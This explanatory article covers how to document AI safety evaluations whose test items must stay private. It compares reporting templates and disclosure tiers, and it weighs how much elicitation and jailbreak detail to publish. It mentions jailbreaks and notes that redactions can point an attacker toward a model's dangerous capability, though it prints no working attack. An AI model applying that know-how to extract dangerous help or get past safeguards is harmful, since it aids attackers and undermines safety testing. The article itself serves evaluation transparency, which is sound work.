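# Datasheets for AI safety evaluations: what to disclose when the test items must stay private

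## What a safety evaluation datasheet is and why it cannot simply publish the test

A safety evaluation datasheet is a structured public document about a test of what dangerous things an AI model can do, or of how well its safeguards hold. The test's builders use it to explain what the test measures, which threat it concerns, what they compare the scores with and how they control the test material, but they leave out the material itself.

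Safety evaluations need datasheets because leading AI companies now cite the results to support claims about how risky their models are. These companies have committed to testing their models regularly for dangerous capabilities, including help with chemical and biological weapons. They publish the results in a model report, sometimes called a model card or system card, that accompanies a new model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for these reports, found little consistency in the details that companies give. NIST, the US standards agency, says in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a request for comments on draft guidance, that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluation are only beginning to emerge.

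### The parts of a safety test

Most of these tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of marking them. Each question or task, together with its answer or scoring rule, is an item. The model attempts every item, often several times, and its score, usually the share it gets right, is an estimate. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation ministry, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range to expect if the evaluator repeated the test with similar questions, runs from 74% to 89%, so a model that gets 87 right may be no better.

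A score needs two more things to count as evidence about safety. One is a threat model, a description of who might cause harm, by what route, and which AI capability would help them. For example, the threat might be a small criminal gang that wants to break into company networks but has nobody who can write the code. A test of writing attack code is relevant to that threat, but even a very hard quiz on the history of hacking is not.

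The other is a baseline, the performance the evaluator compares the model's score with. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, explains in its guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), that baselines help a reader tell whether 10% on a test is strong or poor. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) gives 60.5% as the expert baseline for the biology questions in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), a public test of knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction. With that baseline, a reader can tell that a model scoring 65% on those questions has done better than the experts.

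Readers use evaluation results for different purposes. A developer has to decide whether to release a model and with which safeguards, while a regulator has to decide whether to believe the developer. Other evaluators may want to run the same test on other models or find out why their own results differ, and the public has an interest in whether anyone is checking properly. McCaslin and colleagues argue that governments and outside experts need thorough documentation to avoid being too cautious or not cautious enough, and that the need is greatest for open-weight models, whose developers often cannot withdraw a release.

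### Two reasons for keeping items private

Publishing the items would serve nearly all of these readers, but two largely unrelated problems prevent it.

Some test items would help an attacker if they were published. A test of whether a model can help someone overcome a practical obstacle to building a weapon has to include both the obstacle and the way to overcome it. ISED accepts that good tests of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks may need detailed question-and-answer pairs on making weapons or carrying out attacks. Publishing such pairs would create an information hazard, a risk that comes from spreading true information to people who could misuse it. Write-ups of jailbreaks, the prompts that get a model past its safeguards, carry the same risk.

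The other problem is contamination. Developers train models on text from the web, so a published item can end up in the training data, and a model that has seen the answer may answer correctly without having the skill being tested. Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, point out that the makers of two well-known public benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, drew their questions from contests and practice exams that were already online. They also cite studies in which models that scored well on a set of grade-school maths problems did significantly worse on altered versions of the same problems. An evaluator who wants accurate scores may therefore have to keep even grade-school maths problems private, although they are of no use to an attacker.

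Running a test can also leak its items, even if no one publishes them. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (2024), a review of research on closed models, looked for test data that researchers had exposed this way, by sending it to OpenAI's models under terms that let the company use it for further training.

The remedy depends on whether the evaluator is worried about people misusing the test items or about the items entering a model's training data. For items that people could misuse, ISED proposes sharing the data only with vetted recipients who have a legitimate need. Everyone else would get an account of how the creators built and validated the dataset, some metadata and possibly synthetic examples. To deal with contamination of training data, the evaluator can publish some items, keep the rest as a held-out set shared with nobody outside, and compare a model's scores on the two. A canary string, a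 unique marker in the test files, helps developers filter out the published items and helps evaluators detect later whether a model was trained on them. ISED warns that developers can also use released items to generate similar training data, so the risk falls substantially only if the evaluator withholds a large proportion of the items, though how large is still debated.

Releasing only part of a test makes sense when the concern is contamination, because contamination damages the test as a whole. It doesn't help when the items are hazardous, because publishing even one can cause harm. A responsible developer may be a proper recipient of hazardous findings, because it has to fix the model, but when the concern is contamination, an evaluator should be less willing to give a held-out set to the developer than to anyone else.

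The two problems also differ in how long they last. Benchmarks eventually stop being useful, often because so many models score near the top that the test no longer separates them. Once an evaluator retires a harmless test, contamination no longer matters, so the items can be published and outsiders can finally check them. Hazardous items remain just as useful to an attacker after the test is retired.

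Some test builders have tried to make their items safe to publish by leaving out hazardous information. *The WMDP Benchmark* presents 4,157 multiple-choice questions that experts wrote on the precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous knowledge. Sensitive and export-controlled material was removed so that the whole set could be public. As a result, the benchmark measures knowledge close to the dangerous knowledge, and readers have to infer whether a model has the dangerous knowledge itself. Removing hazardous material also doesn't prevent contamination, and replacing contaminated questions is expensive, because the set cost more than $200,000, or at least $48 a question.

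The Virology Capabilities Test has the opposite combination. It covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting and, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), leaves out explicitly hazardous material. But the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) lists it as private, in a "dual-use" group separate from private tests that map directly onto harmful biological agents or deliberate stand-ins for them. The label "private" alone gives a reader very little information, so a datasheet should state which problem each piece of secrecy addresses. That determines what the reader can reasonably ask for instead.

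### What secrecy costs

Whatever the motive for withholding the items, readers can't judge the test in the usual way, by looking at it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to inspect items by hand where they can before adopting a benchmark. This lets evaluators check construct validity, which is whether the test measures what its makers claim. A test meant to measure practical laboratory skill might actually reward textbook recall, and readers couldn't tell from the total score.

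*Science of AI Evaluation Requires Item-level Benchmark Data* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares a lone benchmark score to an exam average, which does not show whether the exam was any good. Scores on MMLU have kept rising, but the averages alone do not show whether models improved, the questions became too easy or the answers leaked. Results for each item can help. For example, if models that do well on the rest of the test tend to fail one item while weaker models pass it, the answer key may be wrong. A safety evaluator could release these results by item number, without the wording. Outsiders could then run the statistical check but still could not judge the content of the items.

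Readers of a private test's results must also trust whoever holds the test. Bansal and Maini simulated two companies that each sell training data and also rank models, with GPT-4o standing in for one company's experts and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the other's. They fine-tuned one copy of a Mistral model on each company's answers, then had both companies judge the two models on 805 prompts. The model trained on GPT-4o's answers led by 7 rating points when GPT-4o judged, and the model trained on Claude's answers led by 81 when Claude judged. Neither simulated company cheated or passed test questions to its client. The experiment used language models in place of human experts and concerned matters of preference, so it is weak evidence about multiple-choice tests with a fixed key. The result is more worrying for safety tests in which graders mark long free-text answers.

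Keeping a test private also means that some evaluators cannot run it. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* lists lack of access to more hazardous private datasets, including the Virology Capabilities Test, among the constraints that may have led it to underestimate risk. Private items also make results harder to replicate, but they are not the only obstacle. McCaslin and colleagues concede that even a very detailed model report may not allow replication, because the developer may have used a private version of the model or private tools around it. They also cite Volkswagen's manipulation of its diesel emissions tests, which is reason enough not to rely on a company's word.

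### A document about the test and a report of a score

A datasheet describes a test, so the test's builders write it once and revise it when the test changes. Each run of the test on a model needs a new score report, which gives the model version, the settings, the active safeguards and the elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools or extra training used to bring out what the model can do. In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) make this distinction when they compare existing forms of documentation. They note that a document about a benchmark cannot give an overview of how one model performs, but is valuable for the model's report to link to.

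A report of test results and a document describing the test are each hard to use without the other. The Virology Capabilities Test has 279 questions, and 172 of them need images. Beam's developers ran only the other 107, and they caution against reading the result as performance on the full benchmark. Readers need the developers' report to learn that the image questions were left out, and a document about the test to learn what those questions would have covered. Similarly, McCaslin and colleagues note that for its o3 report, OpenAI took ProtocolQA, a published multiple-choice benchmark, and made the questions open-ended so that the test would be harder and more realistic. The change may well have improved the test, but the benchmark's own documentation no longer described the version OpenAI ran.

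A usable disclosure norm therefore has to cover both model reports and datasheets. If it covers only model reports, each developer describes the same private test in its own shorthand. From datasheets alone, the public would learn a good deal about the test but not how hard anyone tried to get the model to pass it.

### Datasheets for datasets and model cards

The word "datasheet" comes from electronics, where every component has a sheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed the same for machine learning datasets. The creators of a dataset answer questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what others should and should not use it for, how they distribute it and who maintains it.

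Much of this carries over to a safety test, including a question about export controls. In the trials, product teams tended to avoid the legal and ethical questions when these had their own section, so Gebru and colleagues spread them through the rest of the form. The same lesson applies to a safety test's datasheet, because people filling it in might well avoid questions confined to a single "hazards" box.

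The form has no place for a threat model or a human baseline, and its designers never meant it as proof of construct validity. They also wanted some of the answers to be full enough for other researchers to reconstruct a dataset without having access to it, which is useful for a collection of face photographs but would leak a test about weapons. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) argues that the original form needs only a few more security questions. That may be right for the security of ordinary datasets, but the added questions would not help readers understand what a score means.

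In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) designed a one- to two-page companion record for the model. They were concerned about models that work worse for some groups of people than for others, so the cards focus on intended uses and results by group. Their worked examples were a smile detector and a classifier of toxic comments. Dhar and colleagues find that the cards have no dedicated structure for safety evaluations or risk assessments.

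Model cards also assume that at least some of the test data is public. Mitchell and colleagues allow a developer to give only basic details of proprietary training data, but they want the evaluation data to include publicly available sets. They acknowledged that a card is only as reliable as the people who write it and doubted that any standard form would soon prevent misleading results, so they also suggested outside audits. A sceptical reader of their smile-detector card could download the photographs and rerun the test, but someone reading the results of a private weapons test has to rely on someone else who has seen the items.

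## Existing reporting templates and what each asks for

Researchers have designed several templates specifically for AI evaluations since the first datasheets and model cards, but none covers everything a private safety test needs. The most detailed is STREAM, which McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2025. They wrote it for model reports, so it covers a model's score as well as the test, and only part of it belongs in a datasheet.

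### STREAM

STREAM grew out of a checklist that Luca Righetti, one of its authors, had written for analysing reports of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests. The three lead authors separately extended the checklist, based on shortcomings they had noticed in recent model reports, and then merged their drafts. Twenty-three experts from government, civil society, academia and leading AI companies commented on the result.

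The finished standard has 28 criteria in six categories:

- **Threat relevance (3 criteria):** the capability and threat model the test concerns, the scores that would show the capability to be present or absent, and an example item with an answer.
- **Test construction, grading and scoring (9):** the number and format of the items, how the builders wrote and checked the answer key, and who or what graded the answers.
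- **Model elicitation (3):** the model version, the safeguards that were active, and the methods used to bring out the model's full ability.
- **Model performance (3):** the scores, their uncertainty, and results under other test conditions.
- **Baseline performance (5):** who the human participants were, how they scored and under what conditions, or else why there were none and what the reader should compare the score with instead.
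- **Results interpretation (5):** the developer's conclusion about risk, the evidence that would have changed it, a forecast of near-term performance, the time staff had to consider the results, and any disagreements among them.

No single test has to meet all 28 criteria, because some are alternatives. Three apply only when people grade the answers and three only when a model does, and neither set applies to a multiple-choice test. Three of the baseline criteria are for tests with a human baseline and two are for tests without one. A multiple-choice test with a human baseline therefore must meet 20 criteria.

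The most useful categories for a datasheet are threat relevance, test construction and baselines, which together contain 17 of the 28 criteria. A test's builders can answer most of these once, before anyone runs the test on a particular model. The other 11 criteria depend on the model and how the evaluator tested it, so they belong in the score report, along with any changes the developer made to the test.

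McCaslin and colleagues set a minimum for each criterion and require a fuller answer for full credit. When people grade the model's answers, the report must at least state whether the graders largely agreed. For full credit, it must give a statistic such as Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. The report must also state, at minimum, how many items the model attempted. If those were only part of the test, it also needs the total and how the evaluator chose the subset. Beam's developers gave all of this for their partial run of the Virology Capabilities Test.

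A grader, who can be anyone outside the company, gives 1 point when a report contains the whole minimum and all or most of the extra detail. A report with the whole minimum but less of the extra detail gets 0.5. A report that lacks any of the minimum gets 0, whatever extra detail it includes. The grader scores each evaluation in the report separately, except on interpretation, where one answer can cover them all. McCaslin and colleagues added the half point to recognise honest but incomplete efforts. In their view, a report gives enough information for independent scrutiny only if it satisfies every criterion.

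Only information in the model report itself counts. If a benchmark's original paper gives a human baseline but the developer's report leaves it out, the developer gets no credit for it. McCaslin and colleagues want readers to have all the evidence in one place so they don't miss anything important. A developer therefore can't earn points by linking to a datasheet. A datasheet's writer can keep each answer short and self-contained so that developers can copy it into their reports.

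A high grade shows that a report is informative, but the test it describes may still be poor and the model may still be dangerous. An evaluator who never checked an automated grader against human graders, or never tried the model under different test conditions, can get full credit on the relevant criterion by briefly explaining why. McCaslin and colleagues accept that a report can meet the standard even if its evaluations are highly flawed, as long as it discloses enough for outsiders to see the flaws. They warn against using the grades to judge whether a model is safe.

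STREAM also covers only benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities. McCaslin and colleagues don't consider it sufficient for red-teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful behaviour, or for uplift studies, which compare what people achieve with and without an AI's help. They offer only preliminary advice on reporting uplift studies, based on interviews with people who have run them. They think extending the standard to cybersecurity or AI self-improvement would be relatively straightforward, but they left that to later work. Some of the wording already fits tests in which a model acts as an agent, such as the requirement to describe what counts as success on a task. They call the 2025 text version 1 and expect to revise it, so a writer should check for a newer version before starting.

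The standard lets a developer redact major parts of the example item if readers can still see how complex the task is. The developer can also withhold other sensitive details without losing credit if an independent party has seen them and vouches for them. But none of the 28 criteria covers handling constraints, the rules on who may hold, see, run, store or train on the items, so a developer could get full marks without disclosing whether its own engineers had copies of the test.

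### Cards for models, benchmarks and audits

Dhar and colleagues propose a much shorter format, the EvalCard. They reviewed 68 papers on evaluation reporting, grouped the problems under reproducibility, accessibility and accountability, and designed the card in response. Each card summarises one model. It lists the languages and types of input tested, then gives a table of benchmarks with the metric, the score when the prompt contained no worked examples, and scores from other ways of prompting. Safety benchmarks have the same columns, and a separate block lists risk assessments by outsiders, with the evaluator's name, the risk, the result and a link.

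Their sample card for OLMo-2-1124-7B-Instruct, a small open model, shows how little this format records about a safety test. It has nine rows of capability results and one safety result, a score of 80.6 on a benchmark called Tülu 3 Safety, with no metric given. A reader can't tell from that row which harms the benchmark covers or whether 80.6 is good. The format is better at showing when results are missing, as on the sample card for Qwen3-4B-Base, where every safety field reads "N.A."

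Dhar and colleagues also want each report to include a way to challenge it. The developer would link to a submission form, name the team that responds, and publish its review criteria and deadlines. None of the 28 STREAM criteria covers this. It would be worth adding to the datasheet of a private test, because outsiders who suspect an error can't look up the item and post a correction as they could with a public benchmark, and can only ask the people who hold it.

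Evaluation Cards are a separate project from EvalCards. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a reporting framework based on a review of 52 papers, and an online tool built on that framework. The framework covers an evaluation's design, preparation, execution, maintenance and publication. It includes baselines, held-out data, contamination and data access, so it comes closer than EvalCards to what a private test needs.

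The tool is less helpful for private tests because it fills in the cards from public material. It combines a community repository of results, catalogues of models, and benchmark descriptions that a language model writes from published papers and online repositories. Reuel and colleagues left out most decisions that aren't publicly documented, since they didn't want to give evaluators another form to fill in. If a test's builders have published little, many fields would probably stay empty, and a reader couldn't tell whether the builders had withheld the information for safety or had never recorded it.

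In the tool, Reuel and colleagues trace each score through up to five levels instead of attaching it only to a benchmark's name. The levels are the family of benchmarks, any larger collection, the benchmark, the part of it used and the metric. In their example, a score of 0.994 for GPT-5 on "MATH" is in fact accuracy on the advanced part of a version called MATH-500. The builders of a private test could easily borrow this feature by giving each part of the test a fixed name. Developers could then report which part a score came from without revealing any items.

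BenchmarkCards, proposed in 2024, describe the benchmark itself, as a datasheet does. According to Dhar and colleagues, they explain what a language model benchmark measures and how to interpret its results. Reuel and colleagues say such a description contains construction, provenance, scoring, splits and limitations. These items were chosen for benchmarks in general. A datasheet for a safety test should include all of them, along with a threat model.

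Audit Cards, from 2025, record the circumstances of an evaluation. The examples McCaslin and colleagues give are the evaluator's computing resources, its access to datasets, and independent review through audit trails or peer review. An outside evaluator could use an Audit Card to disclose that it had seen only part of a test, or that nobody had reviewed its work.

### Guidance from governments

Governments have so far published more advice on running evaluations than templates for describing them. In January 2026, NIST released an initial draft of AI 800-2, written by its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and took comments until 31 March. The draft offers voluntary guidance for technical staff who run automated benchmarks. Its three main sections cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results.

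The draft was probably not yet final in July, when the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its own guidance and still linked to the initial version. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) asked for comments in November on a separate document about uplift, which is also a draft. Citations of either should therefore give the date of the draft.

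Guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science builds on AI 800-2 and is aimed at third-party evaluators. It advises them to define precisely what they are measuring, list what the test leaves out and justify their choice of tasks. It also advises them to number the versions of an evaluation, changing the first digit when the design changes significantly, so that readers can trace a result to the exact version. Version numbers matter more when the test is private, because readers can't compare two versions themselves.

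It also advises evaluators who adjust prompts to get the best out of a model to tune on roughly 70% to 80% of the items and save the other 20% to 30% for the final score, without looking at them in the meantime. This guards against prompts that work well only on the items used to develop them. It doesn't protect the saved items from leaking, since the evaluator may have shared them with the developer or other laboratories. To avoid confusion, a datasheet should call the saved items a held-out set only if nobody but the evaluator has had them.

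The guidance is less useful to someone building a new safety test. It assumes evaluators are using existing tests, and it excludes test-building, the interpretation of results, uplift studies, safeguard tests and evaluations of AI agents. It recommends keeping questions or answers private to reduce contamination, but doesn't cover items that would be dangerous to publish.

The table compares the templates with the network's guidance. The entries for BenchmarkCards and Audit Cards are based on the descriptions by McCaslin and colleagues, Reuel and colleagues, and Dhar and colleagues. A dash marks a point that those descriptions don't cover.

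| Template | Unit documented | Threat model | Baseline | Handling constraints | Withheld material |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Each test in a model report | Actor, route to harm and AI capability | Human baseline, or a reason for having none and an alternative | None | Redacted example item; outside party vouches for omitted details |
| EvalCards | A model | None; benchmark names and, for outside assessments, the risk | None | None | Link to outside risk assessment |
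| Evaluation Cards | A result, linked to its test, run and model | Goals and context, but no separate threat model | Included | Data access only | Blank fields allowed and flagged |
| BenchmarkCards | A test | Risk labels in the automated version | – | – | – |
| Audit Cards | The circumstances of an evaluation | – | – | Evaluator's access to data | Independent review |
| International network's guidance | A run of an existing test | Suggested as evidence of relevance | Recommended where the aim is comparison | None | Private items, to reduce contamination |

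### Objections to reporting forms

Reuel and colleagues write that this kind of documentation has historically had little uptake, because checklists are tiring to complete, make different teams write the same things twice, and produce records that nobody can compare. Their answer is to collect the information automatically and to accept incomplete cards, because a partly filled card is still structured and comparable.

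That is sensible for a survey of thousands of models. It works less well when a company uses a test to argue that its own product is safe, because the company can leave blank whatever weakens its argument. Flagging the blanks helps only if readers know which ones matter. STREAM's fixed minimum suits that situation better, since a developer that omits an inconvenient baseline loses the credit for reporting it.

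Fixed requirements take more work, and safety teams are often short of time. McCaslin and colleagues tried to limit the burden by asking companies and outside evaluators for comments and by writing sample answers, and they found a few sentences were enough for many criteria. They also provide a three-page template, and note that companies can reuse threat models from their published safety policies and leave questions about test construction to whoever built the test. They even hope the template will save time. But they report no trial in which a company timed the work, and their sample answer on elicitation alone is more than 200 words long.

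Dhar and colleagues ask for less so that cards are easy to write. They want developers to have annotated examples and software that drafts entries from technical documents for them to check, and they don't want to require evaluations that would need too much computing power. A model's card can be that simple if each test is described more fully elsewhere. For a private test, the builders have to write that description. This is extra work for them, but it means that developers who use the test don't each have to describe it again.

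People can also complete a form without telling the reader anything, because they learn which phrases satisfy it. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this by replacing vague questions with specific ones. Builders can answer a question about how they developed the test with general reassurance, so STREAM has criteria on who wrote the answer key, what qualifications they had and whether anyone reviewed it independently. McCaslin and colleagues also had five people grade two real model reports with a near-final draft, and used their feedback to clarify the wording so that different graders would reach similar results.

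Specific questions make it easier to spot empty answers, but not false ones. Some STREAM requirements apply only "where applicable", and McCaslin and colleagues concede that outsiders will often be unable to tell when a developer has ignored such a requirement. When the test items are private, readers also can't catch a false answer by checking the answer key.

### Choosing a template and filling the gaps

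A developer reporting results on a chemical or biological benchmark should use STREAM in full. An EvalCard is enough for a short overview of a model's results in many areas, provided it links to fuller accounts of the safety tests. Evaluation Cards suit researchers who want to compare reporting across the field. Outside evaluators can use an Audit Card to disclose how much access they had. The NIST draft and the network's guidance help evaluators plan a run of an existing benchmark, whichever form they use to report it.

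The best starting point for a datasheet is to combine BenchmarkCards, which describe the test itself as a datasheet should, with the 17 STREAM criteria on threats, test construction and baselines, which supply most of the content. For a cyberattack test, the writer has to replace the biological terms with suitable ones, such as the kind of attacker and target. Useful additions from the other templates are a version number, fixed names for the parts of the test, a plan for maintaining or retiring it, and a contact for anyone who wants to dispute a result.

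These templates include at most a note on who had access to the data, so the writer of a datasheet will have to draft the handling constraints almost from scratch. A laboratory with permission to run a test also needs to know whether it may keep the files afterwards, send the questions to a model hosted by another company, or use the model's answers for training. Readers need the same rules to interpret a score, because a developer that kept the items after an earlier run could have trained its next model on them.

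## Deciding what is public, what is shared privately and what is kept

Before filling in a datasheet, the writer has to decide who may read each answer. STREAM lets developers redact sensitive details but mostly leaves them to judge what is sensitive. Labelling a whole test "private" is too crude, because facts such as the number of items and their writers' qualifications are harmless to disclose even when the items themselves are dangerous.

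### Sorting the information

The datasheet's writer first lists everything the team knows about the evaluation, including the items and answers, the threat model, the topics covered, the scoring rules, the prompts, the model's responses, the scores on each topic and any weaknesses the team found. For each entry, the writer considers what an attacker could do with it and what a reviewer could check with it, then decides whether to publish it, share it privately or keep it within the team.

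Some entries, such as a working jailbreak, would help an attacker directly. Others are attention hazards, which draw notice to a dangerous possibility even without details. If a report names the one topic on which a model gives dangerous help, an attacker knows where to start. Published science has attracted this kind of interest before. According to *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025), al-Qaeda's deputy leader started a biological weapons programme in 2001 after studying Western biomedical publications, although the group never carried out its planned large-scale release.

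Secrecy can also keep evaluations from improving. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) points out that evaluation methods are still developing and that companies sometimes test under tight deadlines, so a wider group of experts could suggest improvements if they had more detail.

Many entries are easy to sort. The number of items is useless to an attacker, and a reviewer needs it to judge how uncertain the score is, so it can be public. A working jailbreak is very useful to an attacker, while most reviewers only need to know that the team found one and how long it took. Only the people who have to fix the problem should get the text of the jailbreak.

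A scoring rubric is harder to classify, because it shows how answers earn points but may also spell out the correct procedure. The writer could publish the number of points per answer and the general kinds of error that lose points, and share the full wording only with trusted reviewers.

Atanda and colleagues wrote forms for these decisions at the Meselson Center, the biosecurity group at RAND, a US research organisation. A project leader answers a short set of questions when submitting the proposal and 16 more within eight weeks of starting the project, then answers both sets again before publication. The leader scores the likelihood and the consequences of misuse from 1 to 5, and a five-by-five grid turns the averaged scores into a recommendation. For example, a project with a likelihood of 3 and a consequence of 2 can go ahead, but the team should publish the results without the method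 or sensitive datasets. At higher scores, the team should share results only with people who need them, or not do the research.

The forms also include a question about what benefits the world would lose if the team restricted the information. Managers make the final decision and can call in a panel of experts for difficult cases. Atanda and colleagues acknowledge that the grid is crude for rare events, since it can put a 0.01% chance and a 1% chance in the same row. They recommend extra care with unlikely but catastrophic harms.

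A datasheet's writer would have to apply the scores to each entry instead of to the whole project. The scores would still be guesses, but a colleague can challenge a written guess more easily than an unexplained redaction. It also makes sense to copy the timing, sorting the entries once when the team designs the test and again when it has the results.

### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

For tests of biological capabilities, a writer can start from the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025). The Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, based the tiers on discussions with experts. Its *Publications* page lists briefs up to July 2026 and includes no replacement for the tiers.

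The Forum divides information into 18 categories and gives each a reporting tier, which defines who may receive it. Its precautionary default is that evaluators should share something more widely only when they are highly confident that this won't create an information or attention hazard.

Eleven categories are public. Reports should give the research question, so that other researchers understand the scope of the test, and the general scientific field, such as virology. They should describe the type of evaluation and what it covers, with one example question that leaves out hazardous details. They should also state how much expertise any human participants had, so that readers can judge whether the results are valid. If the evaluator used a public benchmark, the Forum recommends publishing the methods and results in full.

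The other public categories are the models tested, example tasks, the method of analysis, the main findings and the study's limitations. The findings should include the model's accuracy, a general risk level before and after safeguards, and the human baseline if there is one. The Forum wants evaluators to disclose limitations such as low statistical power so that readers don't misinterpret the results.

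Four categories are for trusted networks, which can include government agencies, researchers, other AI developers, important vendors and third-party facilitators:

- **Full threat models.** Experts need the details for technical discussion, but the Forum would keep those for the most severe threats mostly private. How specific the public version can be is a separate decision.
- **In-depth methods.** These may involve hazardous datasets or a company's own benchmarks.
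- **Detailed interpretation of results.** Other experts can use it to improve evaluation methods, but specific results may point to a hazard.
- **Elicitation methods.** They help others reproduce a score, but could also help someone misuse the model.

Because of the restriction on interpretation, outside readers may get a score and a risk level without the full reasoning that connects them, although the Forum allows some of that reasoning to be shared in general terms. The Forum also says that the methods of uplift studies should stay within trusted networks or remain private. McCaslin and colleagues mention a controlled trial in Anthropic's Claude 4 report that measured AI help with acquiring and planning bioweapons. They write that such a trial can be very informative, but less so if outsiders can't examine how the company ran it.

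The trusted group is also large, and evaluators may lose control of what they send to it. One expert told Atanda and colleagues that once the government has information, limiting its spread is very difficult, even when it is meant only for people who need it.

The last three categories are private: specific weaknesses in a model, the data used to train it to do better on a biology benchmark, and private test datasets. The Forum would limit the datasets to developers, evaluators and national security bodies that need them for a decision, although it also sees some value in sharing them through trusted networks. It would let evaluators share a weakness more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months. A fix offers little protection with an open-weight model, because people can keep using the copies they have already downloaded.

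### When the tier depends on the result

The Forum makes disclosure depend on the result for eight of the 18 categories. Four of these are in the public tier, namely the models tested, example tasks, method of analysis and main findings. The other four are threat models, detailed interpretation, elicitation methods and specific weaknesses. In footnotes, the Forum also allows evaluators to be vaguer about the scientific field and the participants after some results.

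The Forum's guidance is inconsistent about whether to name a publicly available model that turns out to be vulnerable. In one place, it says evaluators should identify a model that is already public, because outside security experts may be able to help. In another, it says they shouldn't publish which model they tested if the results show a weakness that could significantly increase biological risk.

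Some experts told the Forum that evaluators should disclose more in every category when they claim a model lacks a dangerous capability. They argue that the evaluator has already checked for the capability that would make disclosure harmful, and that outsiders need the details to review the claim. If the model does have the capability, the evaluator might publish only an overall risk level and keep most of the potentially harmful information private.

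A claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability deserves close review, because a developer may rely on it to release the model with fewer safeguards. But a negative result doesn't make everything about the test safe to publish. A dangerous item is just as useful to an attacker if the model got it wrong. Elicitation methods that failed on this year's model may work on next year's. And if the test was poor, the evaluator may have missed the capability.

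Choosing a disclosure tier based on the result can also reveal the result. Suppose an evaluator tests ten topics and the model has a worrying capability in one of them. The evaluator withholds the details for that topic and, for unrelated reasons, for one other. An attacker who picks at random between the two topics with missing details has a 1 in 2 chance of finding the worrying one, compared with 1 in 10 when picking from all ten.

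Redactions do no harm if they reveal only what the evaluator has published anyway, such as a high overall risk level, but they can do harm if they point to a particular topic, model or method. The evaluator can prevent this by deciding before the test who will see those details, and keeping to that decision whatever the result. The drawback is that some well-founded safety claims will have less public evidence than they could have had.

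Most of a datasheet avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on any model's results, but score reports are more exposed to it. An evaluator can safely say more about a negative result by expanding on general points, such as the study's limitations and the time spent on elicitation, if reports of positive results cover those points too.

### Starting from openness

ISED takes the opposite default in its 2026 guidance, which says evaluators should be as transparent as possible and decide deliberately what to withhold. At a minimum, they should publish the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits of the results and any conflicts of interest. The Forum's categories don't include conflicts of interest.

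ISED names three kinds of material that evaluators may need to withhold: datasets with safety-critical content, findings from adversarial testing that could help attackers, and test sets at risk of contamination. It also distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developers who have to fix the model. These audiences are similar to the Forum's, so the two mainly disagree about what to do when nobody is sure whether a detail is dangerous.

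The table compares the two approaches with STREAM on the entries most likely to cause difficulty.

| Information | Frontier Model Forum | ISED | STREAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Full version for trusted networks | Purpose, risks and context of use public | Actor, route to harm and AI capability public |
| Grading instructions | General method public; detail for trusted networks | Public unless they would help attackers | Brief description public; example prompt for an automated grader can be redacted |
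| Elicitation | Effort and general principles may be public; detail for trusted networks | Settings and prompts public; attack methods withheld | Detailed description public; sensitive parts can be omitted if a third party vouches for them |
| Example item | One, redacted if necessary | Synthetic examples possible | One, redacted if necessary |
| Private items | Those who need them for a decision; sometimes trusted networks | Vetted recipients with a legitimate need | Not required |
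| Weaknesses in the model | Those who need to act; others after a fix or set period | Developers and trusted bodies | Bypass methods can be omitted if a third party has them |

The Forum has a reasonable argument for caution, since an evaluator can publish a withheld detail later but can't take back a published one. But a team that has moved on to its next test has little reason to revisit old redactions, so a review date in the datasheet would help.

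The Forum also accepts commercial reasons for secrecy, such as protecting a company's own benchmark, whereas ISED's three reasons concern safety and the validity of the test. The writer should therefore note next to each redaction whether it protects the public, the test or the company.

ISED's default is better for facts about how the builders made the test, because those facts rarely help an attacker and reviewers need them to judge the test. The Forum's cautious default is better for attack methods and detailed results. Each entry still needs its own review under either default, and experts disagree most about elicitation.

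### The dispute over elicitation details

A model's score can depend heavily on the prompts, tools and extra training the evaluator used. McCaslin and colleagues cite research from 2023 in which individual techniques, including training in tool use and step-by-step reasoning, raised models' benchmark scores enough to rival those of significantly larger models. A low score may mean the model lacks the skill or the evaluator didn't try hard enough. Outsiders can't easily tell which, so McCaslin and colleagues want reports to describe the evaluator's methods in detail.

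For full credit under STREAM, a report must explain how the evaluator designed the prompts, with examples if possible. It must also say what data the evaluator used for any fine-tuning, not just that "custom fine-tuning" took place. Finally, it must give limits on computing time or text length and the settings that control randomness in the model's answers.

The same details could help someone get more dangerous assistance from the model. The Frontier Model Forum therefore limits them to trusted networks, but it acknowledges that many experts wanted them made public and that there wasn't enough consensus to do so. It suggests publishing the number of hours spent or general principles, such as the use of tools.

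Hours spent on elicitation are weak evidence of its quality, because a skilled team might do better in 50 hours than another team that spends 500 on bad prompts. But a reader who learns that a developer spent only an afternoon on elicitation has good reason to distrust a low score.

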